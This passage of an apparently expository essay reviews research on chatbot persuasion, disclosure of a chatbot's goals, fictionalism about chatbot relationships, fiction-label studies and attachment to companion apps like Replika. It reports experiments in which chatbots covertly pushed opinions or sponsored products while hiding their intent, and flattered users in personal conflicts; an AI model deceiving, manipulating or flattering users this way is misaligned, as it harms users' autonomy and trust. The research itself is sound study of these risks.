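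DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, provide evidence that does not rely on such memories. They had ChatGPT argue with 2,144 Americans about an economic misconception each of them held, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. Some participants first read a warning that the model was biased against their party. The strongest warning reduced the change in belief by 28% (95% confidence interval 16% to 40%). In the transcripts, people who had read it wrote and argued more, and showed little sign of losing interest or dismissing the chatbot outright.

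A notice that mentioned bias without a political direction had significantly less effect than the partisan warnings. People seem to need to know which way a chatbot is pushing, or have a reason to take it personally, before they resist. This result supports the explanation only indirectly, because the warning was about the chatbot's bias rather than a goal its operator had set.

### When disclosing a goal may not be enough

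Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's disclosure revealed the chatbot's goal, its method, its wording and the instruction to hide the goal all together, so the experiment can't show which of these mattered. The instruction to hide the goal may have caused much of the reaction, since people tend to resent concealment. A company that printed only "Maya aims to discourage family loans" might get a weaker reaction.

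The researchers also chose policies on which an earlier chatbot had been especially persuasive, and they required everyone to stay for at least two rounds. Outside an experiment, some people would close the window after reading the card, which would strengthen the protection. Others would see the same card every day and stop reading it. Participants saw the disclosure once and gave their opinion right after the conversation, so we can't tell from this result whether the effect would last beyond that day or continue if people saw the disclosure repeatedly.

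A shopping experiment found a much smaller benefit from disclosure. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), people chose an e-book with help from a chatbot instructed to promote a randomly selected fifth of the catalogue. Without disclosure, 61.2% chose a promoted book. When the researchers warned people in advance and marked the promoted books "Sponsored", 55.5% did, and the difference was not statistically significant.

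Given the reported standard errors, the disclosure could have reduced the figure by anywhere from zero to about 12 percentage points. Halving the chatbot's influence, as the disclosure did in the policy experiment, would have lowered the figure to the low forties, well outside that range. The disclosure may have had less effect on book choices because people choosing a book have no earlier opinion to defend, so they have little to argue about. They are also used to sponsored results and may not take the label as a sign that the chatbot's advice is slanted.

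Describing a chatbot's tendencies may not help much either. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people talk to a chatbot that took their side in a real personal conflict. A banner warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong slightly reduced trust, but it did not significantly reduce their belief that they were in the right or increase their willingness to make amends.

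The title is stronger than the data support, because the result for being in the right is consistent with a reduction of up to about 0.2 standard deviations, more than the researchers' smallest effect of interest, 0.15. Still, people may find it harder to resist flattery than an argument for a policy they had doubts about. Someone who already thinks that refusing the brother was the right decision has no reason to argue when Maya tells them so.

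All of these disclosures were true, because researchers wrote them. In a real product, the company that sets the chatbot's goal would also write the disclosure and would have a reason to be vague. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's participants considered the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties against it after reading the intent disclosure. The AI label alone had neither effect. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore argue that such disclosures should be binding and open to audit. Users could not easily check them by talking to the chatbot. When Salvi and colleagues told their chatbot to hide its intent, it still led 40.7% of people to a promoted book, and only 14.6% reported noticing any bias.

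## The argument that users are engaged in make-believe

Many people who know that a chatbot is an AI still confide in it, thank it and miss it. Chatbot fictionalism is the view that these people are pretending that someone is there, as they would with a character in a novel, film or game, and are not confused. If so, Maya's users have more in common with the innkeeper's players than Maya's profile suggests. The pretence might also protect them, just as theatregoers don't call an ambulance for a poisoned character because they know the poisoning is pretend.

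### Props and pretending

The view builds on the philosopher Kendall Walton's 1990 theory of fiction. *The Sorrows of Young Chatbot Users* (Voinea, Register and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with children playing doctor, using a cup as a stethoscope. Walton would call the cup a prop, an object that determines what the players should imagine under the rules of the game. When one child holds the cup to another's chest, it is true in the game that the doctor is listening to the patient's heart. None of the children believes the cup is a stethoscope. To take part, they only have to accept that the rules apply to them.

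In a novel, the text is the prop. Readers of Dostoevsky's *The Idiot* are supposed to imagine that Prince Myshkin has epilepsy, and someone who denied it would have misunderstood the book. Walton thought a text could work this way even without an author. If cracks in a rock happened to spell a story about three bears, people could enjoy the story while knowing that nobody wrote it. A language model's replies could likewise lead people to imagine a speaker, even if the model means nothing by them.

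People can also have strong feelings about things they only imagine. Someone watching a horror film about snakes may be afraid, with a faster heartbeat, without believing that there is a snake in the room. Walton called such reactions quasi-emotions. Philosophers disagree about whether they are the same as ordinary emotions.

### Real feelings for an imagined partner

In 2024, the philosophers Joel Krueger and Tom Roberts applied this idea to emotional relationships with AI. In one of their examples, a bereaved person talks to a chatbot that imitates a dead relative. The person knows that the relative is gone, but acts as if the relative were answering and takes real comfort from the conversation. They don't think this requires a conscious decision to pretend. In their view, the pretence often shows only in what people do, as when someone replies "you're welcome" to a supermarket checkout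 that has thanked them.

They also propose that people become more emotionally invested in an AI the more they imagine it having a life between conversations, just as viewers of a sitcom imagine its characters going on holiday or changing jobs between episodes. If Maya mentions on Monday how the weekend went, the user has more to imagine and, on this account, more to care about. Kirk and colleagues' trials fit the proposal only partly. Their relationship-seeking models claimed to have experiences, and people became more attached to them, but attachment peaked when the models were only moderately relationship-seeking.

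### How a fictional speaker can convey facts

Many philosophers hold that words have meaning only if the speaker intends to communicate something or is following social conventions. In *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, Mallory (2023) argues that the chatbots of the time did neither. Their replies would then be literally meaningless, and anyone who found meaning in them would seem to be under an illusion. Mallory proposes instead that the replies have meaning within a game of make-believe in which a fictional character utters them.

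Mallory reinterprets the story of Weizenbaum's secretary as a case of make-believe. If she had believed that ELIZA was an intelligent being, she would presumably have thought she was among the first people to meet a new form of life, and she might have worried about switching it off at night. Mallory finds it more plausible that she was like a theatregoer who cries at a character's death, but concedes that, unlike Weizenbaum, Mallory was not there.

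Reeves and Nass thought that people respond socially to machines automatically, which requires neither delusion nor make-believe. Someone who thanks a self-checkout machine may just be in the habit of saying thank you. The difference matters because someone engaged in make-believe knows they are pretending, while someone acting from habit may not be thinking about what the machine is at all.

Players can learn facts about the real world from a game. In Walton's example, someone says that the town of Crotone lies on the arch of the Italian boot, and the listener learns where the town is by imagining Italy as a boot. Mallory argues that people often use chatbots like this. Within the game, Apple's assistant Siri tells the user that a film starts at eight, and the user goes to a real cinema in time to see it. Whether the user should trust the answer depends on how reliably the system's output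 matches the world. Mallory thinks the same is true of a pocket calculator, which people also treat as if it were answering questions. Players can put the same questions to a Ouija board, but its answers don't reliably match the world, so they shouldn't act on them.

### The reassuring inference

Fictionalism can seem to show that there is little to worry about:

1. Users know that the chatbot's character is a pretence.
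2. People don't commit themselves to things they are only pretending.
3. The character therefore has limited influence on what users believe and do.

Critics of emotionally responsive chatbots fear that users will become dependent or deluded, lose autonomy or be exploited. In *Chatbot-fictionalism and empathetic AI*, Friend and Goffin (2025) describe fictionalists as not very worried about these harms. They argue that fictionalism helps explain how people interact with chatbots but does not resolve the ethical concerns.

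Some fictionalists are more cautious. Krueger and Roberts take no position on whether emotional investment in AI is good for people, and Mallory accepts that some users are deluded. But a company could easily use the inference to defend a product like Maya, so each step needs testing.

### Do users know that it is pretence?

Some users are clearly engaged in make-believe. Voinea and colleagues quote a woman who had customised ChatGPT to act as her boyfriend and said, "I don't actually believe he's real", though she added that his effects on her life were real. Another woman compared her relationship with a chatbot to reading romance novels, and a bereaved user said of a chatbot imitating a dead man, "I just wanted to pretend it was really him". These quotations can't show how common such make-believe is, because journalists and researchers had asked these people to explain themselves and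 then chose what to quote.

In *Social Chatbots and Character*, Bell (2026) studied what users write without being prompted by a researcher. From June to August 2024, Bell followed popular discussions in the Reddit forum for Character.AI, a platform where people chat with AI characters, many of them created by other users. The forum had more than 2.6 million members.

Many of the posts were complaints that bots played their characters badly. One user was annoyed that a "pure evil character" would develop a conscience if the user mentioned being sad. Others complained that bots playing characters from existing stories described themselves wrongly or forgot whom they were playing. This is partly what fictionalism predicts, since these users judged the characters as fiction and distinguished a character from the bot playing it.

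However, they often blamed the bot as if it were an actor who had forgotten the script. Bell concludes that they attributed a human-like mind and will to it, and notes that they rarely mentioned the language model. On this interpretation, a user can know that a villain is invented and still believe that something with a mind is playing the villain.

The wording of complaints is weak evidence for such a belief, because people also complain that a printer refuses to cooperate. Some users blamed the developers or the character's creator. A fictionalist could reply that the careless actor is also part of the pretence, and forum posts alone can't show whether that is true.

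Some users wondered whether a human was playing the character. One panicked when a character interrupted a role-play with "wait what". Another was so unsettled by characters claiming to be real people that they sent the same messages to one character from several phones, and the replies persuaded them that no human was writing back. Character.AI addressed this question in its FAQ. Weizenbaum had expected odd replies to eventually destroy the user's image of their conversation partner, but here slipping out of character made the partner seem more human.

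Bell calls this a hypermimetic response, in which a user fears or enjoys the feeling that a person is writing the replies, while basically knowing that no one is. At the time, every chat carried the notice "Remember: Everything Characters say is made up!", which Bell sees as conflicting with what users experienced.

But the notice described the conversation as fiction without stating whether a person or an AI was writing, although the platform's name was a strong hint. A person role-playing a vampire also makes everything up. The worried users may have understood that the conversation was fiction but feared that another person was taking part and had read everything they typed. In late 2024, Character.AI changed the notice to state that the chatbot was an AI and not a real person.

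Bell's study cannot show how many users had these doubts, because it concentrated on popular threads in one forum, and people are more likely to post about a fright than about an ordinary chat. Bell also could not see the conversations the posts described. Still, the study is a good reason not to assume that every user of a product full of fictional characters has a settled view of what they are talking to.

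### Does pretence limit commitment?

Not everything said in a game of make-believe is part of the pretence. When children stop playing doctor, the patient who was told to stay in bed for a week gets up, but a child who learned during the game that a stethoscope goes on the chest still knows it afterwards.

The reassuring inference doesn't account for this difference. Maya's user might pretend that Maya is a friend, or might pretend to have a brother who wants a loan. The advice is part of the fiction only if the user is pretending about the brother and the loan. If the brother and the loan are real, the user can know that Maya is invented and still treat "Don't lend him any more" as advice. Mallory's account depends on this possibility, because it is meant partly to explain how people learn from chatbots.

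The players who talk to the innkeeper are not automatically safe either, because the innkeeper's advice is about a fictional loan only as long as they keep their own families out of the game. According to Voinea and colleagues, chatbot users often bring facts from their own lives into a story they make up with the chatbot. The woman with the ChatGPT boyfriend, for example, told it about her life and her fantasies, and it invented two other lovers for itself.

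Knowing that a chatbot is an AI does little to protect people from its influence. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's chatbot persuaded people who knew it was an AI. However, it was not playing a fictional character, so the experiment did not test whether a fictional frame would have protected them.

Roberts has since developed the fictionalist view in *Talkative AI and the fiction of artificial minds* (2026). Its abstract, in Neuroscience News' *AI Make-Believe Allows Deep Emotional Bonds Without Moral Guilt*, describes chatbot fictions as unusual because users help create them, take part in them, and can find the real world mixed with the imaginary one. In the University of Exeter's *“Fictional” chatbots help explain popularity of artificial intelligence*, Roberts says this could be dangerous because chatbots can follow the headlines and polls and offer opinions on them, and those that seem friendly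 but are unreliable "may persuade their users to believe things that are false, unjustified, or unethical".

Roberts combines fictionalism with a warning about influence, so fictionalists don't have to accept the reassuring conclusion. The warning is a prediction from a philosophical argument, not an experimental result.

A fictional frame might even make people easier to influence. Voinea and colleagues cite the idea that a story lowers readers' defences by absorbing them in another world. Their main historical example is Goethe's 1774 novel *The Sorrows of Young Werther*, which was followed by reports of more suicides among young men. Those reports are weak evidence about fiction's effects, and the sociologist David Phillips, who introduced the term "Werther effect" in 1974, studied newspaper coverage of real suicides rather than novels. Experiments that compare what people believe after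 reading fiction and non-fiction provide a better test.

### Attachment without false belief

Of the harms that critics fear, only delusion requires a false belief. A user could dismiss all of Maya's opinions and still feel unable to stop talking to it. The idea of a parasocial relationship similarly predicts that people can become attached without holding a false belief.

Roberts's work is partly about a different question: what users think they owe the AI. He argues that people are willing to reboot a chatbot or wipe its memory because they know that "little is at stake, morally speaking". Even if he is right, a lot could still be at stake for the user, who might delete Maya without guilt and then miss Maya for months.

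Users may also have more qualms than this suggests. Many participants in Kirk and colleagues' four-week trial chose to say goodbye to the AI, although they may have done so out of habit or curiosity rather than moral concern.

### Novels, games and the responsibility of companies

Voinea and colleagues use fictionalism to argue that companies have more responsibility for their chatbots, not less. They compare three kinds of fiction:

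| | Novel | Video game | Chatbot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Creator's control | Complete until publication, very little afterwards | Sets the rules and can often change them later | Sets the initial personality and limits, and can change them at any time |
| Response to the user | None | Adapts within fixed limits | Adapts to each user |
| User's part | Reads and interprets | Makes choices within the rules | Helps to create the character and story |
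| Stopping points | Chapters and a last page | Usually levels or missions, though some online worlds never stop | None built in |

They then apply a standard under which people are morally responsible for a harm if a reasonably prudent person in their position could have foreseen it and taken steps to prevent it. Novelists can rarely foresee how a particular reader will react, and they can't rewrite a copy someone already owns. AI companies can monitor conversations and update a chatbot while people are using it. They can't predict which users will become dependent, but they can foresee that some will. Voinea and colleagues conclude that companies can be morally responsible for harm nobody intended, even if they can't predict every reply the chatbot gives. If serious harm keeps occurring despite precautions, they think a company may have to withdraw the product. Their argument concerns moral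 responsibility, not the legal liability at issue in lawsuits over Character.AI.

Most of this argument would work without fictionalism, because the makers of a navigation app can also foresee some harms and fix their product after release. Fictionalism adds the charge that companies make the fiction "leaky". A companion chatbot usually appears in the same kind of messaging window that people use with their friends, without the chapter headings or loading screens that mark other fiction. It may remember earlier conversations, comment on real events, or write that it missed the user yesterday. If a company weakens the fictional frame to keep people engaged, it can't fairly defend itself by pointing out that users knew it was fiction.

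This charge depends on facts that a philosophical argument can't establish. Voinea and colleagues presume that commercial incentives explain the design, which is plausible, but a messaging window is also the obvious way to present typed conversation. An experiment is needed to find out whether the window makes people lose track of the fiction.

The charge also poses a problem for their own fictionalism. On Walton's account, people are playing a game only if they consider themselves subject to its rules. A user who no longer realises there is a game has stopped playing, so fictionalism may not describe the people whom leaky design harms most.

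The comparison by medium also doesn't fit every product. The innkeeper is a chatbot inside a video game, and it can adapt to each player while keeping to one role and one setting. A company could also give Maya a title screen and end the story after ten chapters. The fictional frame depends on how a company designs the character rather than on whether the product is a chatbot.

### What argument can settle

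Some of these disputes don't need an experiment. Whether a chatbot's words are literally meaningless depends on what meaning is. Any sad film shows that people can have real feelings without a false belief. It is also logically possible to pretend there is a speaker and still believe what the speaker says, so the reassuring inference does not follow from fictionalism alone.

It may still be true that people who treat a chatbot as fiction are harder to influence, but that needs evidence. So do the claims that most users treat chatbots as fiction, that they keep doing so over months of conversation, and that a realistic messaging window makes this harder to sustain. To test the effect on influence, researchers could randomly assign people to talk to Maya or the innkeeper, have both characters give the same advice about participants' own lives, and measure what participants believe and do afterwards.

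It is harder to establish that someone is pretending. Krueger and Roberts allow for pretence that is unreflective and shows only in behaviour, but a person who really believed in Maya might behave the same way during a chat. Questionnaires don't necessarily help. Most of Schimmelpfennig and colleagues' participants rated a chatbot as conscious, but a fictionalist could say that they were still playing along when they filled in the form.

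Mallory's discussion of the secretary suggests that it is better to check whether the rest of a person's behaviour fits the supposed belief. Users who sincerely believe that Maya is conscious should hesitate to delete the app even once the conversations bore them, whereas users who are merely fond of Maya would then have no reason to keep it.

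## What fiction labels and game settings do to belief

Labelling a story as fiction has usually made little difference to what readers believe afterwards, although the evidence for this is weaker than it first appears. Psychologists have tested this since the early 1990s by having people read printed stories and then asking them about the real world. Knowing that the innkeeper is fictional may therefore not be enough to make the character less influential than Maya. An unrealistic setting seems to reduce influence more than a label does. Games also limit their characters in ways that a label doesn't, for example by restricting what they talk about and by ending.

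### One murder, two labels

Green and Brock (2000), in *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives*, had 97 students read "Murder at the Mall", a nine-page story in which a psychiatric patient stabs a college student's little sister to death. All the students read the same text, which the researchers had adapted from a true account. Some got it in newspaper columns, with a bold note stating that the events had happened recently and that an Ohio daily had reported them. Others got it in the layout of a literary magazine, with a note calling it a short story and any resemblance to real people a coincidence.

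The story contains no argument, but it could leave readers thinking that stabbings are common, that psychiatric patients need supervision when they go out, and that the world is unjust. When asked about all three subjects, students who had read the story labeled as fiction gave much the same answers as those who had read it labeled as news. They also liked the two sisters just as much. Two more experiments with the same story, one with 69 students and one with 274, found no significant effect of the label either. In the larger one, some students read that the murder was a doctor's dream.

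However, a label can't have much effect on readers who miss or forget it, and about a third of the students in each experiment couldn't correctly say afterwards which label they had seen, even though it was in bold print.

Among students who remembered the label, calling the story fiction sometimes made a difference. In the 69-student experiment, those who took the story for news favoured restricting psychiatric patients more than those who took it for fiction, by 11 points on a 120-point scale, or roughly half a standard deviation. The gap was similar in the 274-student experiment, at about 10 points, and narrowly missed significance, but students who took the story for a dream answered more like those who took it for news than those who took it for a short story. In the original experiment, by contrast, readers of the "fiction" version thought stabbings were more common than readers of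 the "news" version did.

The gaps may also be an artefact. Green and Brock suspect that some students misread the question about the label and answered whether they thought the story was true. Sceptical readers would then have answered "not true" whatever label they had seen. Analysing only the students who answered correctly would keep these sceptics in the fiction group and remove them from the news group, so the news readers would look more persuaded even if the label had no effect.

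In their last experiment, Green and Brock made sure students noticed the label by having them circle whether the story was fiction or nonfiction before they began. Only 11 of 165 got it wrong afterwards. The new story was about a starving boy and his dog adrift on the ice. Its readers agreed more with statements about loyalty and friendship than people who had read an unrelated story or none (4.75 compared with 4.50 on a seven-point scale). The label again made no significant difference.

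This is the fairest of the four tests, but it was too small to be conclusive. The story's total effect was about 0.4 standard deviations. If the fiction label had halved that effect, an experiment with about 80 readers per label would have missed the difference more often than not. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's intent disclosure roughly halved a chatbot's persuasive effect, so this test could have missed a protection as strong as theirs.

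Later work has mostly agreed, but it has not closed this gap. In *When Fiction Is Just as Real as Fact* (2017), Hartung, Withers and colleagues gave 1,742 people a short story, telling some that it was fictional and others that it was based on true events. The label had no detectable effect on how absorbed readers became or how well they remembered the events. The researchers suspect that earlier studies that did find differences were measuring what people expect from a newspaper or a novel, rather than the effect of believing that something happened. They did not ask about readers' beliefs. A 2016 meta-analysis by Kurt Braddock and James Dillard found an average correlation of .17 between encountering a story and holding beliefs that match it. Its comparisons of fictional and factual stories gave mixed results.

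### Facts picked up from stories

Green and Brock's stories only implied their conclusions, but fictional characters also make direct claims about the world. In 1997, Deborah Prentice, Richard Gerrig and Daniel Bailis had students read stories whose characters made unsupported claims in conversation, such as that mental illness is contagious. Readers became more inclined to accept the claims, but only if the story took place at a university other than their own. Christian Wheeler, Green and Brock repeated the experiment three times in 1999, and students accepted the claims wherever the story took place. These later results give no reason to expect a distant setting, such as a fantasy inn, to be especially persuasive.

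Fiction can also introduce errors into people's general knowledge. In *Learning Facts From Fiction*, Marsh, Meade and Roediger (2003) had people read short stories containing correct and incorrect facts and then take a general knowledge test. People used the stories to answer the questions, whether the facts were right or wrong, and did so more after reading a story repeatedly. They knew they were drawing on the stories, but reading a fact in a story still made them more likely to believe they had known it before the experiment. This was true even of wrong answers that people rarely gave without having read the story.

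Fiction can mislead people about facts they already know. An article in The Conversation describes an experiment in which people took a quiz on facts such as the world's largest ocean (the Pacific) and rated their confidence in each answer. Two weeks later they read stories in which characters got the same facts wrong, for instance by mentioning in passing that the Indian Ocean was the largest. When they retook the quiz, they missed questions they had answered correctly the first time, including some they had been most confident about, even though the researchers had warned them that the stories might contain false information.

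A wrong answer on a quiz is weaker evidence of influence than a changed opinion. Someone who writes "the Indian Ocean" may be putting down the first ocean that comes to mind, and would probably check before betting money on it. People also have little reason to argue with a character about oceans, but they may have strong views about lending money to a brother.

In *Learning errors from fiction* (2006), Marsh and Lisa Fazio tested ways to protect readers from errors in stories. Warning students about the errors did not reduce their reliance on them. Neither did simplifying the prose, which should have left readers more attention for checking. Having students press a key each time they noticed an error reduced their reliance on the errors but did not eliminate it. Dreyer (2013), summarising the experiments on the blog OnFiction, reports that students later repeated 5% of the errors they had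 caught while reading.

*Slowing presentation speed increases illusions of knowledge* found that readers reproduced more of the errors when the stories were presented more slowly, unless they had to judge every sentence as they read. Readers can evidently spot many of the mistakes but don't look for them unless something keeps prompting them. A title screen that players see once is more like the warning than the key press. Asking players to judge each of the innkeeper's lines would be more like the key press, but few people would keep playing.

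A game's fantasy setting may protect players from false beliefs better than a title screen that labels it fiction. In *Amazing Stories*, Horton, Rapp and colleagues (2014) put correct, incorrect or neutral information into realistic and unrealistic stories and found that people used less of the misinformation from the unrealistic ones. According to The Conversation, David Rapp thinks readers may be able to keep what they read in such stories separate from what they know. If so, *The Hobbit* would distort people's knowledge of the world less than a historical novel with the same number of mistakes.

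It isn't clear that this protection extends to advice. A player has good reason not to apply the price of a horse in the innkeeper's kingdom to real life. But "Money lent to family never comes back" would be equally true or false in either world, and the claim that mental illness is contagious, which readers took from realistic stories, is similarly general. An unrealistic setting might therefore stop players from applying the kingdom's facts to real life without stopping them from believing its proverbs.

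### Why absorbed readers argue less

Green and Brock attribute these effects to absorption in the story, which they call transportation. An absorbed reader's attention, feelings and mental images are focused on the story's events, and some real-world facts become harder to recall. Green and Brock suggest that absorption makes a story more influential because readers argue back less, feel as if they have lived through events they imagined vividly, and give more weight to the views of characters they have grown fond of. Readers can be absorbed and influenced in these ways without thinking that the story is true.

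They measured absorption with 15 statements, such as "I was mentally involved in the narrative while reading it". More absorbed readers held beliefs closer to the story's and liked the characters more. A 2013 meta-analysis by Riva Tukachinsky and Robert Tokunaga also found an average correlation of .32 between absorption and outcomes such as beliefs and attitudes.

To see whether absorbed readers were less critical, Green and Brock asked the students in their 69-person experiment to reread the murder story and circle anything that seemed false. The more absorbed half circled about 4 passages on average, and the less absorbed half between 10 and 11. That fits the theory, but the causation could also run the other way, since it is hard to stay absorbed in a story that keeps seeming false. In Green's later study of 152 students, *Transportation Into Narrative Worlds*, students who were more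 absorbed in a story also found it more realistic, but the causation could again run either way.

The experiment with the boy and the dog provides better evidence because the researchers changed how absorbed people became. They told some students to read normally and others to look for words too difficult for a child of about ten. The students looking for hard words were less absorbed, and their agreement with the story's values averaged 4.65, compared with 4.86 for normal readers and 4.50 for people who hadn't read the story. The task therefore removed more than half of the story's influence. It may also have kept some students from following the story, although on average both groups missed fewer than one of the questions about its content. When Green and Brock adjusted for those answers, the difference in beliefs was no longer significant (*p* = .10), but it remained significant when they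 adjusted for how many story elements people mentioned in their comments (*p* = .04).

Calling something fiction might even lower people's guard. In *Fact Versus Fiction Labeling*, Chung, Garst and colleagues (2006) gave 392 students a speech and told them it was either delivered in real life or taken from a drama. Students examined the speech more critically when they thought it was real, but they found it about equally persuasive either way, possibly because the fiction label made it less credible but also less likely to provoke objections. This experiment is especially relevant to the innkeeper because the students read an argument rather than a plot, and advice about a loan is also an argument.

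Unlike intent disclosure, which made people argue back more, a fiction label gives them no reason to resist. If anything, it suggests that the author wants to entertain them.

Absorption could also make some claims less influential. *Learning misinformation from fictional sources* points out that people who follow a plot focus on how events fit together, so they may not remember a fact that doesn't affect what happens next. They might forget an innkeeper's passing remark about loans, for example, but would more easily remember one that matters to the plot, as when the merchant's own brother ruins him.

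### Forgetting where a claim came from

Appel and Richter (2007), in *Persuasive Effects of Fictional Narratives Increase Over Time*, tested whether beliefs picked up from fiction grow stronger with time. General theories of persuasion predict that they fade, because readers haven't thought about them very hard. The study gave 58 people a 19-page story about a student's kidnapping, based on one that Gerrig and Prentice had used. Its characters made 16 claims about the real world, half of them false. Some readers, for example, were told that exercise weakens the heart and lungs. Another 23 people read an unrelated story. Half of the participants answered questions about the claims in the same session, and the other half two weeks later.

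Reading a false claim lowered people's agreement with the truth in the same session by 0.34 points on a nine-point scale, compared with reading an unrelated story. After two weeks, the difference was 0.61 points. Psychologists call this kind of growth a sleeper effect.

The growth is less certain than the paper's title implies. The statistically significant result is that the gap between true and false claims widened, partly because agreement with the true claims also rose slightly. The increase of 0.27 points for the false claims alone could be chance, judging by the reported standard errors. It is safer to conclude that the effect had not faded after two weeks, which is still hard to reconcile with the general theories.

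Appel and Richter attribute the result to source forgetting. Right after finishing the story, readers know that the claim about exercise came from an invented character and partly discount it. Two weeks later, they may remember the claim but not the character, and so no longer have a reason to doubt it. The researchers didn't test whether participants had forgotten the source. They suggest testing this explanation by reminding people of the story when they answer the questions. If forgetting is the cause, the story's effect should then no longer grow over time.

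Marsh and colleagues' results suggest that forgetting the source isn't necessary. Their readers knew they were using the stories but still tended to think they had already known the facts before reading them. A player could likewise remember the innkeeper's remark and feel that the innkeeper had only repeated common knowledge.

Marsh and colleagues also found that after a week, the stories had the strongest effect on facts that people had already been tested on once. Answering a question seems to fix the answer in memory, even when it is wrong. Readers are rarely tested on a novel, but a companion that remembers previous conversations may bring up the brother every few days, giving the user another chance each time to rehearse what it said.

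### What limits a game character

A label affects how people interpret a character's words. Most game characters also come with limits on what they can say, where and for how long. An open-ended chat removes these limits one by one:

| Limit | The innkeeper | Maya |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Role | Rents out rooms and passes on rumours | Friend, adviser or partner, as the user prefers |
| Topics | The inn, the road and the kingdom | Anything, including the user's real brother |
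| Place | Behind the bar, while the game is running | The user's phone, with notifications at any hour |
| Rules | Talk serves a purpose in the game, such as finding the next quest | No task to complete |
| Ending | The merchant travels on, and eventually the story finishes | None, and memory carries each conversation into the next |

Printing "Maya is a fictional character" on every screen would change nothing in the right-hand column. The innkeeper also wouldn't start talking about the player's family if the company deleted the game's title screen.

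Of these limits, the one on topics probably affects belief most. The story experiments measure how much people discount a claim they have read, but a character that can't discuss personal finance never makes a claim about it. The fixed role may reinforce this, because few people would think to ask an innkeeper about a loan agreement, though they might well ask a friend who seems good with money.

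The limit on place could make a claim's source easier to remember. The player heard the innkeeper's opinion of moneylenders in a candlelit room in an invented kingdom, which is a distinctive memory. Maya's opinion arrived in the same list as messages from the user's sister and bank. If source forgetting works as Appel and Richter propose, the user should forget sooner that the opinion came from Maya. This is an inference from their theory, and their experiment did not vary where people encountered the claims.

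An ending limits repetition, since a player who has finished the game stops hearing from the innkeeper. This matters because repeated reading strengthened the effect of Marsh and colleagues' stories. A chatbot's memory could also blur the line between fiction and fact. If a stored summary of an evening's role-play recorded that "the user's brother owes money" without noting that he was the merchant's brother, the chatbot might bring him up the next week as a real person.

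Running a character on a language model weakens these limits unless developers enforce them. An innkeeper in an older game can't discuss a bank loan because nobody wrote the lines. A language model can, and an instruction to stay in character may not prevent this, since Kirk and colleagues' models easily dropped written instructions about their manner. A developer who wants a firm limit could have players choose from a list of replies, or have a separate program block anything outside the game's subjects. Character.AI's Stories format, in which users steer a plot by making choices, is a step in this direction.

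### From printed stories to AI characters

Printed stories are an imperfect guide to AI characters because readers can't ask a story questions. Readers of "Murder at the Mall" all got the same nine pages, and none could ask whether their own local mall was safe. A player can tell an AI innkeeper about their real brother and get advice that fits his situation. Because the player is seeking information, they will probably weigh the answer more carefully than readers weigh a passing remark. But the answer will also be more relevant and easier to act on. The first difference should reduce the character's influence and the second should increase it, and the story experiments can't show which effect is stronger.

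Playing a game also differs from reading. Players who talk to the innkeeper while managing supplies and watching for thieves are a little like the students who hunted for difficult words, and might take in less of what the innkeeper implies. But choosing every step of the merchant's journey might also absorb players more than reading about it would.

An obviously invented speaker can still influence people, as the beluga avatar did in the shopping experiment. However, the avatar discussed real packaging, and participants knew the conversation was about real shopping, so the experiment did not test the effect of an invented world.

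The research on stories provides less evidence about attachment. Green and Brock's readers liked the murdered girl and her sister as much when the characters were presented as fictional as when they were presented as real, which fits the idea of parasocial relationships. But the readers had read only nine pages about them, and liking a character on a questionnaire is much weaker than being attached enough to miss one.

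If the results for printed stories carry over, labelling the innkeeper as fiction will do little to reduce its influence on players' beliefs about the real world, and setting the game in a fantasy kingdom will do somewhat more. The limits on topics, place and duration look more promising than either, but none of these experiments varied them, so the case for them rests on reasoning about opportunity and memory.

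An experiment could separate the effect of a fiction label from that of the limits by using one language model to build four versions of an innkeeper: one with both, one with only the label, one with only the limits, and one with neither. With about 200 people per version, it would have an 80% chance of detecting an average effect of 0.2 standard deviations for either the label or the limits. The researchers would need to question participants again some weeks later, after they had time to forget who told them what.

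The researchers could test the label by having every innkeeper give the same advice. They couldn't test the limit on topics this way, because it works by keeping the innkeeper from giving that advice. To test the limit, they would have to let people play freely, then compare how much each version changed their beliefs and decisions.

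## Attachment and pressure to stay in companion apps

Conversations with Maya have no set ending, so they continue until the user leaves or the company changes the product. Researchers have studied both events in companion apps, which are built for ongoing social or romantic conversation with an AI persona. Many users of these apps report stronger bonds than people in month-long trials. But they chose the apps themselves, and researchers often recruited them from fan forums, so we can't tell from most of this evidence whether the apps caused the feelings. The main exception is a set of randomised experiments on how a companion replies when someone says goodbye.

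### How close users feel to Replika

Replika gives each user one companion, and paying subscribers can choose whether it is a friend, partner, spouse, sibling or mentor. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 101 users recruited through Reddit. They rated Replika and seven other relationships on closeness, satisfaction and whether they could count on the other party when things went wrong. Replika scored higher than a close friend on all three measures, and only a close family member scored higher than Replika.

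According to the paper's abstract, users feel closer to Replika than to their best human friend. But the survey question was about "your close friend (other than Replika)", who may not be their best friend. The wording also implies that Replika is a close friend. The participants were unusual too. Most had monthly subscriptions, 37% saw Replika as their partner, and they felt about as close to colleagues and acquaintances as to apps and brands. The survey can't show whether Replika had displaced their friends or they had few close friends to begin with.

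For a second survey, the researchers recruited 120 users through Replika's official forums with the help of its chief executive. The users imagined that various things had ceased to exist and rated how much they would mourn each one. Replika scored 64 out of 100, below a pet (75) but significantly above a favourite game character, app, car, voice assistant or brand.

This is one of the few direct comparisons between a companion and a game character, and it suggests that people would miss Maya more than the innkeeper. However, the participants were Replika enthusiasts, who may not care much about games. They also expected to be almost as disappointed by losing the game character (70) as by losing Replika (75), and the difference wasn't significant. Across everything they rated, the hours they spent with something explained more of the variation in mourning than the type of thing it was. They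 gave their favourite brand a mourning score of 47, so the scale probably registers feelings much milder than bereavement.

### When Replika changed

In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content. The company responded by removing erotic role-play worldwide without warning. Companions that had flirted the day before answered "let's change the subject". Some users described this as rejection or heartbreak, and forum moderators posted links to suicide prevention hotlines. In late March, the company let users who had joined before February restore their old companions.

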